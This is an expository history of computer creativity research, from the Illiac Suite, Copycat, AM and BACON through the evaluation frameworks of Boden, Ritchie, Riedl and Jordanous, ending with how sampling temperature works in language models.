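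In a talk in November 1957, Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Mathematicians could judge the first prediction and critics the second, although Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to agree. No program had clearly done either by 1967.

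### The Illiac Suite

By then, Hiller and Isaacson, two chemists at the University of Illinois, had already used the university's Illiac computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. Hiller was also a composer. An audience at the university heard three movements of the quartet in August 1956, while the Dartmouth workshop was still meeting.

Hiller and Isaacson thought a computer suited composition because it could produce a lot of random material and then select from it according to rules. Their program generated random numbers that stood for notes and tested each note against rules of counterpoint, the craft of combining melodies that sound at the same time. The rules limited a melody's range, for example, and forbade certain awkward leaps. If a note broke a rule, the program drew another. When no note fitted, it erased everything it had composed so far and began again. BBVA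 OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* calls this approach "generate and test".

The movements, which Hiller and Isaacson called experiments, used different rules. The first began with single melodies of 3 to 12 notes and went on to two-part and four-part writing with a limited set of rules. For the last movement, they replaced most of the rules of counterpoint with Markov chains, in which the probability of each note depends on the notes just before it.

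Testing each note as it is generated makes random composition practical. Suppose that at every point in a 12-note melody, half of the available notes obey the rules. A program that writes the whole melody before testing it will produce an acceptable one about once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts, or about 49,000 notes. A program that tests each note immediately needs about 24. The rules work much like the clicks in Simon's safe. These figures ignore dead ends, where a series of acceptable notes has no acceptable continuation, which sometimes forced the program to start over.

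The *Illiac Suite* is a simple case of guided randomness. The variety came from chance and the guidance came from people, mostly through old rules for writing in an established style. Those rules were useful for catching mistakes but not for picking out melodies worth hearing, so every finished passage was equally good by the program's test. Hiller and Isaacson did not measure what listeners thought, so the only judgments of the music were opinions.

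Newell, Shaw and Simon counted programs that composed music among their examples of machines that did something creative. A program that generates notes at random and tests them is still doing search. The main difference from the Logic Theorist is that Hiller and Isaacson's program used most of its knowledge to reject notes it had already drawn, while the Logic Theorist used its knowledge to decide what to try next.

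### Copycat

Hofstadter and Mitchell developed Copycat in the 1980s to study how people see one situation as similar to another. It solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as how to change *xyz* in the same way that *abc* changes to *abd*. The obvious method, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, fails because nothing comes after *z*, and Hofstadter and Mitchell did not allow the alphabet to start again at *a*.

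Copycat runs many small pieces of code without a central plan. Each does one minor job, such as recording that *b* follows *a* or proposing that *c* in one string corresponds to *z* in the other. The program picks the next piece at random, but pieces with higher urgency scores are more likely to run. It makes most of its other decisions the same way, including which of two conflicting descriptions to keep.

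A number called the temperature, which runs from 0 to 100, controls how random these choices are. Copycat computes it from how well its current description of the puzzle fits together. At the start the program has no description, so the temperature is high and weak options have a fair chance of being picked. As a consistent description forms, the temperature falls and the program picks the strongest option more often.

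Suppose one option scores three times as high as the other, and the program raises both scores to some power before it draws between them. With a power of 0.5, which suits a high temperature, the program picks the higher-scoring option 63% of the time. With a power of 4, which suits a low temperature, it picks that option 99% of the time.

One path through the *xyz* puzzle goes like this:

1. Copycat records that both strings run forward through the alphabet. It describes the change from *abc* to *abd* as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor", and it matches *c* with *z*. The temperature falls.
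2. It tries to replace *z* with its successor and fails, because there is none. The temperature jumps to 100, and the program starts to break up its description at random.
3. Because the trouble involves *z*, the program gives more weight to the idea that *z* is the last letter of the alphabet, as *a* is the first. A piece of code may now propose that *a* corresponds to *z*.
4. If this match survives, the others turn around to fit it. The left end of one string corresponds to the right end of the other, and forward corresponds to backward. The description of the change becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor". The program changes *x* to *w* and answers *wyz*.

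Copycat answers *wyz* in only a minority of runs. More often it describes the change as replacing the last letter with *d* and answers *xyd*. But runs that produce *wyz* have a lower final temperature on average, because more of the description fits together.

Copycat therefore gives rough measures of both halves of the standard definition. Over a thousand runs on one puzzle, the frequency of an answer shows how uncommon it is for this program, and the final temperature shows how coherent the program's reasons for it are. Many people also find *wyz* the more elegant answer. However, both measures depend on choices by Hofstadter and Mitchell, who wrote the formula for the temperature and chose the program's concepts, such as "first", "last" and "opposite". Mitchell compared Copycat's answers with those that people find plausible, which tests how well the program models people and only indirectly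 whether its answers are good.

Copycat defines the role of chance more precisely than Rochester did, since he did not say how a machine would determine when to depart from normal methods. Copycat's choices become more random when it fails and less random when it succeeds. Hofstadter used chance because a program cannot identify which of many ideas deserve its effort before it has spent some effort on them. Weighted random choice lets the program spend most of its effort on promising ideas without abandoning the rest.

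### AM and its critics

The Logic Theorist, Copycat and the program that composed the *Illiac Suite* all worked on tasks that people had set. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he described in his 1976 Stanford thesis, looked for new mathematical concepts instead of solving a given problem. It began with about 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and other collections, and about 250 heuristics for finding more concepts and guessing how they are related.

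AM searched without a fixed goal, guided by an agenda of tasks such as "find examples of this concept" or "generalize that one". Each task had a score for how interesting it was, along with the reasons for that score. AM worked on the top task for a limited time before moving on to whichever task was now highest. Work on one task could produce new concepts and suggest further tasks, and a task moved up the list when several heuristics suggested it for different reasons.

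AM's route to prime numbers began with an early concept, a test for whether two collections are equal. A looser version tested only whether they are the same size. AM then looked for a standard form that would be identical for all collections of the same size, and got it by replacing every item with the same symbol. The collections *a, b, c* and *x, y, z* both became three identical marks, which served as the number 3. AM then derived addition and multiplication from operations on collections, and got divisors by running multiplication in reverse.

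One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly three divisors (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on) are all squares, and their square roots (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) have exactly two divisors. Because of this pattern, AM raised the score of numbers with two divisors, which are the primes. It later conjectured that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

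AM could not prove anything, and it never reached some basic concepts, including remainders and infinity. Mathematicians already knew the important results it found. The scores on its agenda measured how well a concept met Lenat's own rules for what is interesting, and Lenat judged the results himself by comparing them with known mathematics.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticized the work in 1984 in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*. They argued that Lenat's thesis did not explain how the program had obtained its results. The thesis described a simple, uniform procedure that applied general heuristics to whatever task was on top of the agenda, but some of the heuristics it listed were very specialized, and its description of the procedure was inconsistent between passages. The step from "same size" to numbers was a troubling example, because everything AM did in number theory depended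 on it, and the rule behind it seemed to have hardly any other use. A reader could not tell whether general rules had led AM to numbers or whether Lenat had, perhaps without meaning to, written a rule that led there. Ritchie and Hanna also complained more broadly that researchers cannot build on an impressive program if nobody can say what makes it work.

Lenat and John Seely Brown answered in the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, which defended AM's discoveries but explained them differently. AM stored its concepts as short programs in LISP, the language McCarthy developed in 1958, and made new concepts by modifying those programs. LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful mathematical function often gives another useful function. For example, the LISP test for equal lists checks that the first items match and then applies the same test to the rest of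 the lists. Deleting the check on the items leaves a test for equal length.

This explanation resembles Rochester's guess that a hunch is a small error in a system whose small errors give almost sensible results. LISP was such a system for elementary mathematics, but Lenat found that it was not one for heuristics. His next program, EURISKO, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts, but its small changes to heuristics written in LISP almost always gave useless results. To make small changes meaningful again, he and Brown had to design a new language in which a heuristic consisted of dozens of separate parts.

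Lenat and Brown's reply makes AM easier to understand but less impressive as a discoverer. If they were right, AM did well largely because someone had already designed a language in which good ideas lie close together. The creative work would then include choosing that language, which AM did not do.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon had always expected his theory to cover science as well as logic. In his memoir of Newell, he wrote that finding a proof is no more "logical" and no less "intuitive" than looking for a law that connects the planets' distances from the sun with their periods, the times they take to go around it. BACON, a series of programs that he developed with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, did exactly that. At its core are three rules:

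- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities increase together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity increases while another decreases, calculate their product.

The table applies these rules to modern values. *D* is a planet's average distance from the sun, as a multiple of the earth's, and *P* is its period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
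|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* increase together, so BACON calculates their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio decreases as *D* increases, so BACON multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That quantity increases as *D*/*P* decreases, so BACON multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*². The result is constant to within about 0.2%, and BACON reports the law that the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its period, which Johannes Kepler discovered in 1618.

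BACON also has to ignore combinations that only reproduce a quantity it already has, such as *P* × *D*/*P*, which is just *D*. The programmer has to decide how much a quantity can vary and still count as constant. The program involves no chance, and a person can follow each of its steps.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected in 1992, in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, that people had done the hard part before BACON started. The program received only two columns of numbers that its programmers already knew to be related. They thought Kepler might have needed a few hours rather than 13 years if someone had handed him a list of distances and periods and told him to find an equation that connected them.

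A stronger objection is that the distances BACON received already depended on a theory. Astronomers could not observe a planet's average distance from the sun directly. They recorded the directions in which planets appeared from a moving earth, and Kepler could work out distances only because he believed that the planets go around the sun. Giving BACON only the two relevant columns mattered less, because even with 20 quantities for each planet it would have had only 190 pairs to try, which is easy for a computer.

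In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the planetary data as two unlabeled variables, and four found Kepler's law. The result supports Simon's claim that ordinary problem solving is enough for the step that BACON takes. It also supports Chalmers and his colleagues, because a step that students can complete in a laboratory session cannot be what took Kepler years.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had made a similar criticism in the 1980s. He argued that creativity is mainly a matter of finding problems, and that for a truly creative problem nobody knows the problem, the method or the solution beforehand. Liu, summarizing this argument, notes that BACON's creators knew all three. Csikszentmihalyi added that discoverers have to convince other people, because an idea changes a field only when experts in that field accept it. As a compromise, Liu divides creative work into finding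 a problem, finding heuristics for it and finding the solution. He thinks the Logic Theorist and BACON model only the search for the solution, and that recognizing a discovery is up to society, not a computer.

Simon defended his position in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987). He agreed that scientists not only find laws in data but also formulate problems, design experiments, and invent instruments and new ways to represent things. But he thought that they do all of this by the same heuristic search that people use to choose a chess move or diagnose a disease. Words such as "creativity" and "genius" could therefore be dropped or defined in familiar terms. He also admitted that a scientist must obtain suitable data before looking for a law.

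Simon also discussed the role of chance in discovery. A person picking wildflowers may come across gold by chance, but has to notice it and know that it matters. On this view, chance affects what a person comes across, but the prepared mind that notices it explains the discovery. KEKADA, a program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, put part of this idea into practice. It simulated the research by which Hans Krebs found how the body makes urea, and when an experimental result differed from its prediction, it searched for an explanation.

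Simon also offered a discovery of his own as evidence. In a long text, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. He probably first saw data showing this around 1936, and in 1954 he found that a fraction 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) of the different words occur exactly *i* times. He then imagined an author adding one word at a time, and so found a process that would produce this pattern. One clue came from a table of integrals, where he dimly remembered seeing similar fractions.

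The story fits Simon's theory but is weak evidence for it. He conceded that he remembered the steps only sketchily and had no notes. Boden (1994) remarks in *Precis of The creative mind* that inventors, scientists and artists rarely know how their original ideas arise. Simon also admitted that he and Kulkarni had not yet worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to repeat his earlier discovery about how people make decisions. The claim that scientists find problems by the same search they use to solve them was still mostly a prediction, because the programs he could point to had received their main problems from people.

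### How much credit belongs to the programmer

Some programmers shared the credit for results with their programs, though Lovelace's objection implies that the programmer deserves all of it. Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet of warships that won a national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981. The program found loopholes in the rules that human players had missed, but Lenat regularly reviewed its results and discarded the poor ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

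From the 1970s, the painter Harold Cohen developed AARON, a program that made drawings and later paintings, each different from the others. *On the Modelling of Creative Behavior* (1981) sets out his broad design for a program that would behave creatively. Many viewers gave AARON more credit than Cohen did, but he did not consider it creative. It followed the rules he had given it, learned nothing from one picture to the next and never changed its standards. Cohen thought a creative artist has to learn from earlier work and change standards, so he would not have called AARON creative however many original pictures it made.

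Programmers who already know the answer can build a path to it into a program without intending to. Lenat knew about prime numbers and BACON's programmers knew Kepler's law, so this could have happened in both cases. When a critic finds a suspiciously convenient rule or a well-chosen column of data, neither the critic nor the programmer can easily show whether it gave the answer away. This doubt mostly disappears when a program produces something its makers did not know, as the Logic Theorist did with its elegant proof. The makers still chose the axioms and heuristics, but they could not have chosen them to reach a result they had never seen.

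Meta-DENDRAL, a chemistry program from Stanford, passed this stricter test in 1976. Chemists identify a molecule by breaking it apart in an instrument called a mass spectrometer and weighing the pieces. Meta-DENDRAL searched the measurements of known molecules for rules about which bonds break. Its rules for some steroids were new, and a refereed chemistry journal published them. Outside experts had therefore accepted a program's results as new and useful, which is close to the standard definition of creativity.

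A referee's approval is a yes-or-no judgment of one article in one field, so it could not show whether Meta-DENDRAL was more creative than Copycat, or whether a later version of either program had improved. Researchers had checked proofs, enforced rules of harmony, measured temperatures and compared results with textbooks, but had not agreed on a test that would apply to more than one of these programs.

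## Definitions and tests of machine creativity before language models, 1990 to 2016

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden set out a theory of creativity that applied equally to theorem provers, joke generators and programs that paint. Over the next 25 years a small group of researchers, who called their subject computational creativity, tried to turn such ideas into tests. In *Computational Creativity* (2012), Simon Colton and Geraint Wiggins wrote that the field had formed only in the previous dozen years.

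### Boden's theory

An idea is new to its maker if that person or program has never had it before, and new to history if nobody has. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thought research should concentrate on ideas new to their makers, because these include historic discoveries as well as everyday ones, such as a witty remark. On this view, the program BACON could be creative even though it found Kepler's law more than 350 years after Kepler, provided its programmers had not given it the answer.

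Boden also described three ways of producing new ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style. Researchers wrote a set of rules for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses that generates every one he designed, along with others that he did not design but that experts recognize as the same kind of house.
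- Transformational creativity changes the rules of a field so that ideas become possible which the old rules excluded. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have thought of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

Boden considered combination the easiest of these for people and the hardest for computers. A program can combine stored ideas endlessly, but it needs a great deal of general knowledge to pick out the combinations that make sense. To understand Macbeth's description of sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve, for example, a reader has to know that people mend clothes by knitting and that sleep eases worry.

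JAPE is a program limited to making riddles. It fills in templates using a network of more than 30,000 entries that records the sound, spelling and meaning of words. One result is "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) describes Kim Binsted's test of the riddles on children, who could reliably tell JAPE's riddles and published jokes from random combinations of words. They found the published jokes funnier, but the difference disappeared when Binsted left out the riddles from JAPE's weakest templates. This was fair because joke books also leave out failures. The experiment was unusual for the period because it compared a program with both people and chance, but it measured quality, not novelty.

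The best candidates for transformational creativity were programs that imitate evolution: they make random changes to rules and keep the results that someone or something selects. In Karl Sims's graphics program of 1991, a person chose the most attractive of 12 images, and the program bred new ones from it. The program could place one image-making program inside another, so a new image might look nothing like its parents. Artists found this frustrating because they could not keep a style long enough to develop it. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes in his own system, and got forms that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his work.

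Some critics argued that a computer could never evolve a new ability, such as a new sense, because its programmer decides in advance what kinds of input it can receive. Boden answered with an accident at the University of Sussex. Researchers were evolving electronic circuits to produce a regular signal, and one circuit became a crude radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The accident shows that such a transformation is possible, but nobody could plan to repeat it in another room, because it depended partly on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in on a workbench.

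Boden's theory is better for describing examples than for deciding cases. She admitted that any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is fundamental. A lenient judge would pass a program for altering one number in its own rules, and a strict one might fail a real transformation because it looked worthless at first, as doctors once dismissed Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands. Researchers have applied the theory widely, but usually by argument. For example, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, concluded from how engineers train the models, not from a calculated score, that the models of the time could manage combination or exploration at most.

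### Ritchie's criteria

Graeme Ritchie, who had criticized Lenat's account of AM, wanted criteria that other people could check. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) revised and extended a list he had published in 2001. He used only a program's output as evidence, because people judge human artists without observing their thought processes. He also wanted to find out which methods lead to creative results, and a definition that favored certain methods would have assumed the answer.

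Judges give each output two scores between 0 and 1. Typicality is how clearly the output belongs to its kind, for example whether a text is a poem at all, and quality is how good it is. Ritchie called the examples that influenced the program's construction the inspiring set, and he counted an output as new if it was not among them. Most of his 18 criteria are ratios. One of the most demanding is:

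(new outputs that are good but untypical) / (all new outputs)

Suppose a program writes 200 poems, 20 of which copy poems in its inspiring set. Of the 180 new poems, 45 score above the quality threshold, and judges consider 27 of these typical and 18 untypical. The criterion is the share of new poems that are good but untypical, which is 18/180 = 0.10. The share that are good and typical is 27/180 = 0.15. Ritchie suggested that good typical work roughly corresponds to Boden's exploratory creativity, and good untypical work to transformational creativity.

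The result depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing four-line Spanish stanzas modeled on a 16th-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 stanzas, of which 24% counted as good with a threshold of 0.7, 50% with a threshold of 0.5, and 68% with a threshold of 0.3. The share that was both good and untypical ranged from zero to 21%, depending on the combination of thresholds.

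Others changed what the scores meant. Francisco Pereira and colleagues evaluated Divago, which blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird" into new ones. They defined quality as how well a result met the goal that guided the program's search. In one of three trials the average quality was 1.0, the maximum, which shows only that Divago reached its goal. Another team had judges rate 21 computer-made melodies, found one that was untypical but good, and concluded that the program could produce creative melodies. Ritchie objected that researchers were treating his list of criteria as a scorecard. He had meant them to choose criteria from it and give reasons for each choice.

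In 2008 Dan Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, imagined a program, RASTER, that would wrongly pass the criteria. RASTER fills a grid with random black and white dots, compares the result with a random picture from the web, and repeats this until the two nearly match. It then presents its image. Its output is always recognizable, and it has no inspiring set to copy. Fifteen of the eighteen criteria turn out to be redundant or impossible to apply, and RASTER meets the other three.

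But RASTER only reproduces pictures that already exist, and it does so absurdly slowly. Its images have 450 × 350 = 157,500 dots, so there are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible images, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Ventura suggested adding a measure of efficiency, such as the share of generated images that a program keeps. This would distinguish blind chance from guided randomness, a difference Ritchie had left out by looking only at the results.

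A program that deserves to pass can also fail on these ratios, because they count all its bad poems, while people do not judge human poets by the drafts they throw away. A program that writes one masterpiece and 999 bad poems scores 0.001 on the criterion above, even if the masterpiece is better than anything its rivals produce.

Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) thought such measures would be more useful for designing programs than for grading finished ones. To check whether a programmer had built the answers in, they proposed removing one piece of knowledge and running the program again. If the program loses good results that were already known, but none that were new, the knowledge probably served only to reproduce the known ones. Someone could have applied this test to the suspicious rule that led AM to numbers. Its weakness is that it counts only exact copies as known results. Gervás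 found that WASP would always score zero for this kind of tuning, because no stanza was identical to its model, however similar.

### Judging the process and the case against a Turing test

Colton, who had built a mathematical discovery program and an automated painter, disagreed with Ritchie's approach of judging programs only by their output. He thought people also need to perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in the way a program works to consider it creative. Ventura replied that one could claim all three for RASTER. It searches at random, which might pass for imagination, compares its images with real ones, which might pass for appreciation, and presents only its successes, which might pass for skill. Because Colton's test depends on what observers perceive, a program could pass it through a good description as easily as through good work.

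In 2011 Alison Pease and Colton argued against testing creativity with a version of Turing's imitation game, in which judges try to tell a program's works from people's. They argued that the easiest way to pass is to imitate an established style, so the test discourages novelty. They also objected that the test hides how and why a work was made, which normally affects how people value it, and that it leaves no room for machine work that is good in its own way.

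David Cope's music program Emmy illustrates their objection to imitation. Douglas Hofstadter had thought such methods could not compose music of human quality, but he changed his mind after playing some of Emmy's new "Chopin mazurkas". Emmy could do well in a blind comparison with Chopin even though it was imitating his style. The test could also wrongly fail AARON, because a judge might take its unusual colors as a sign of a machine. Cohen said that AARON used color schemes he would not have had the courage to use himself.

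Pease and Colton proposed describing which creative acts a program carries out, such as inventing a concept, producing an example of it, choosing a standard of beauty or explaining the work. They also proposed measuring the effect on an audience, including how much people like the work and how much thought they give it. This method covers more than an imitation test, but it needs an audience for every program, as Ritchie's ratings do. Blind comparison remained attractive because it is simple and stops judges from marking a work down because a machine made it.

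### The Lovelace Test and Lovelace 2.0

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that Turing's test had encouraged programmers to build shallow systems that trick people. They wanted a test of whether a machine originates anything, the ability that Lovelace had denied the Analytical Engine. A program passes if it meets three conditions:

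1. It produces an output.
2. It did so through processes that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

*The Lovelace Test Responds*, a blog post, quotes a passage that explains why flukes are excluded. If a factory robot mistakenly attached a spare tire to a car's bumper, and designers saw in this the beginnings of a new kind of car, nobody would credit the robot with the invention.

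The main difficulty with the original Lovelace Test is that it may be impossible to pass. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that anyone able to build a program could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the program learns, its designer could work out what data led to the result. The outcome depends on what counts as an explanation. If a general account of the method is enough, every program fails, including the Logic Theorist with its elegant proof. If the designer has to explain why the program produced this output and not another, a large neural network might pass easily, even with a worthless output, since none of the test's three conditions concerns quality. A program could also stop counting as creative once somebody understood how it worked.

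The test did not lead to a series of results that researchers could compare. Nearly two decades later, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) asked again whether any program had passed, and still held that surprising results are not the same as creativity.

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, does not depend on whether anyone can explain the program's output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee who knows the type of work can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The program passes if the evaluator agrees that its work is of the right type and meets all the constraints. The work need not be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage.

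To compare programs, each evaluator starts with one constraint, then sets a new task with two, then three, and stops at the first failure. The score is the average number of tasks passed. Suppose three evaluators see a program fail for the first time at the fourth, sixth and second tasks. It has passed three, five and one, so its score is 9/3 = 3. (Riedl's formula averages the numbers of the failed tasks, which gives 4, although he describes the result as the number passed.)

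Lovelace 2.0 measures convergent thinking more directly than creativity. A dull story that satisfies 20 constraints scores higher than a brilliant one that fails the second. An evaluator can choose strange constraints to force something new, but then much of the novelty comes from the evaluator. However good AARON's paintings were, it would fail as soon as someone asked it for a story. "Includes a cat" and "reads the same backward" also count equally toward the score, although the second is much harder to satisfy. Riedl conceded that researchers might need a way to measure the difficulty of constraints.

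Riedl argued that the test also measures intelligence, because writing stories on demand takes common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds. If he is right, some kinds of creativity require general abilities, though the reverse does not follow.

His paper reports no trial of the test. He expected every existing story generator to fail, mostly because programmers had to describe each story's world to the program beforehand. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives the amount of human work as the test's main drawback. Each task has one more constraint than the last, so an evaluator who watches a program fail at its 21st task has read 21 works and checked 1 + 2 + … + 21 = 231 constraints. Fifty evaluators would make 11,550 checks for one program, and would have to start again if its makers changed it.

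### Jordanous's fourteen components

Anna Jordanous approached the problem through the way people talk about creativity. She compared the words in academic papers about creativity with those in papers on other subjects, and grouped the words that were typical of the first set. Jordanous (2012) arrived at 14 components:

- active involvement and persistence
- dealing with uncertainty
- competence in the particular field
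- general intellect
- generation of results
- independence and freedom
- intention and emotional involvement
- novelty and originality
- progression and development
- social interaction and communication
- spontaneity and subconscious processing
- thinking and evaluation
- value
- variety, divergence and experimentation

The standard definition of creativity covers only novelty and value. Most of the other components on Jordanous's list describe the maker or the process. She combined the list with a three-step evaluation procedure. Researchers state what creativity means for their kind of program, derive standards from that definition, then test the program against the standards and report the results. She applied the procedure mainly to programs that improvise music, and people with knowledge of improvisation helped decide which components mattered most.

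An invented example shows how much that decision can change the result. Program A scores 8 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for social interaction, while program B scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If novelty counts three times as much, A wins by 6.75 to 4.75, and if interaction counts three times as much, B wins by 6.25 to 4.25. Researchers who follow the procedure may still disagree, but they have to show where.

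A hard-working, competent program could score well on most of the 14 components without ever producing anything new, while one that produced a brilliant proof could score poorly because it has no feelings about its work and doesn't communicate with anyone. Whether intention belongs on the list was still in dispute in 2026. *Creativity and Machine Learning* describes the procedure as more of a framework for designing evaluations than an evaluation method. The procedure therefore produced no common scale, since two teams can follow it correctly and measure different things.

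### Schmidhuber's compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, proposed a measure that needs no judges. He developed it from 1990 and gave a full statement in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). An observer who finds a pattern in some data can store the data in fewer bits, the zeros and ones of computer memory. Schmidhuber held that data are interesting to the extent that the observer is getting better at compressing them:

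interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

An observer who sees 1,000 zeros and ones and notices no pattern needs 1,000 bits to store them. If the observer then discovers that the same 20 digits repeat 50 times, storage takes only 20 bits for the block and perhaps 30 for the instruction to repeat it. The interest is the number of bits saved, 1,000 − 50 = 950. On a second viewing there is nothing left to learn, so the interest is 50 − 50 = 0. A truly random sequence also scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, even if it is new to the observer, because it has no pattern to find.

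The measure also applies to science. If recording the orbital period of a planet or asteroid takes 10 bits, recording 100 of them takes 1,000. Kepler's third law gives the periods from the distances to the Sun. If the law takes 20 bits to write down, discovering it saves 980 bits, and 10 more for each further asteroid. Schmidhuber described a creative machine as a learner that compresses what it observes, joined to a part that chooses actions and is rewarded for the learner's progress. Such a machine would look for things it does not yet understand but can learn to.

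Progress in compression, however, measures learning rather than usefulness. Someone who discovers that a neighbor's wallpaper repeats every 20 tiles makes progress by this measure, but nobody else needs the discovery. The measure could also wrongly reject a new vaccine that saves lives without simplifying any data, or a work so unfamiliar that its first audience finds no pattern in it. No program can calculate the shortest possible description of arbitrary data, so researchers have to choose a particular learner, and the score depends on how good that learner is.

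Related ideas reached mainstream research as rewards that encourage a program to explore. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a program for reaching unfamiliar situations in video games, and showed that the reward was mathematically related to how much the program learned. The program made great progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are rare. But the researchers judged success by the score, treating curiosity as a means to raise it, and did not measure creativity.

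### Why mainstream AI did not adopt the tests

Most researchers in artificial intelligence measured progress by accuracy on shared datasets. They collected questions with known answers, set some aside for testing, and reported how many a program got right. In the ImageNet competition, for example, programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. In 2012 a neural network failed on about 15% of the pictures, against about 26% for the next best entry. Laboratories could calculate their own scores without hiring judges, and anyone could compare the results.

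The creativity researchers had nothing similar. Each group usually tested its own program on its own task, and Pereira and colleagues attributed the difficulty of using Ritchie's criteria to a "lack of canonical problems". Carolyn Lamb and colleagues (2018) doubted the reliability and validity of many proposed evaluations, and thought the choice among them confusing enough to tempt researchers to invent their own. In *Modeling Creativity* (2013), Tom De Smedt built a program that generated ideas by analogy. He found the results interesting but had trouble establishing whether they were new and useful.

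Accuracy also conflicts with novelty. An answer key contains only answers that somebody already has, so a program scores well by agreeing with people, and an idea that is new to history cannot be on the key. The main exceptions are problems where a computer can check an answer that nobody has seen before, such as a formal proof. Accuracy also had a practical advantage. Engineers could train neural networks with a closely related score, calculated automatically after every few examples, but they could not collect millions of ratings from poetry judges.

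John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve other programs, partly got around the lack of an answer key for creative work by relying on existing institutions. He and his colleagues called a result "human-competitive" if, for example, it qualified for a patent or merited publication as a new scientific result, regardless of whether a machine had produced it. Patents cannot be used to judge most of the work that creativity researchers cared about, though, since British law excludes literature, music, art and mathematical methods from patenting.

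Mainstream researchers training neural networks to generate pictures chose a measure of their own that a computer could calculate. In 2016 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the Inception score, which uses an image classifier. The score is high if the classifier assigns each picture to a category with high confidence and the pictures cover many categories. A generator that produces ten kinds of perfectly recognizable object equally often scores 10, and one that produces only one kind scores 1. The score rewards something like Ritchie's typicality together with variety. A program that copied its training pictures would also score well, while one that invented a convincing new kind of object could lose points because the classifier had no category for it.

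## Randomness and variety in language models, 2018 to 2026

The Dartmouth founders conjectured that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, guided by intuition, but they had no competent program to add randomness to. Large language models, whose development took off after OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, come close to being such programs. They can write fluently without randomness, and users can add as much as they like by raising one number, the sampling temperature. If the conjecture is right, some temperatures should make the writing more creative.

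### How a model draws the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, which depends on all the text so far. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here *T* is the temperature, exp(*x*) is *e* raised to the power *x*, and the sum covers all the tokens. The computer then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose there are only three candidate words, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The table shows their probabilities, rounded to two places.

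| Temperature | Word with score 3 | Word with score 2 | Word with score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Close to temperature 0, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score, and at very high temperatures all three words become about equally likely. Temperature changes how strongly the scores affect the draw, but it never makes a word with a lower score more likely than one with a higher score. Copycat adjusted its own temperature as it worked, but a language model's temperature normally stays where a person has set it.

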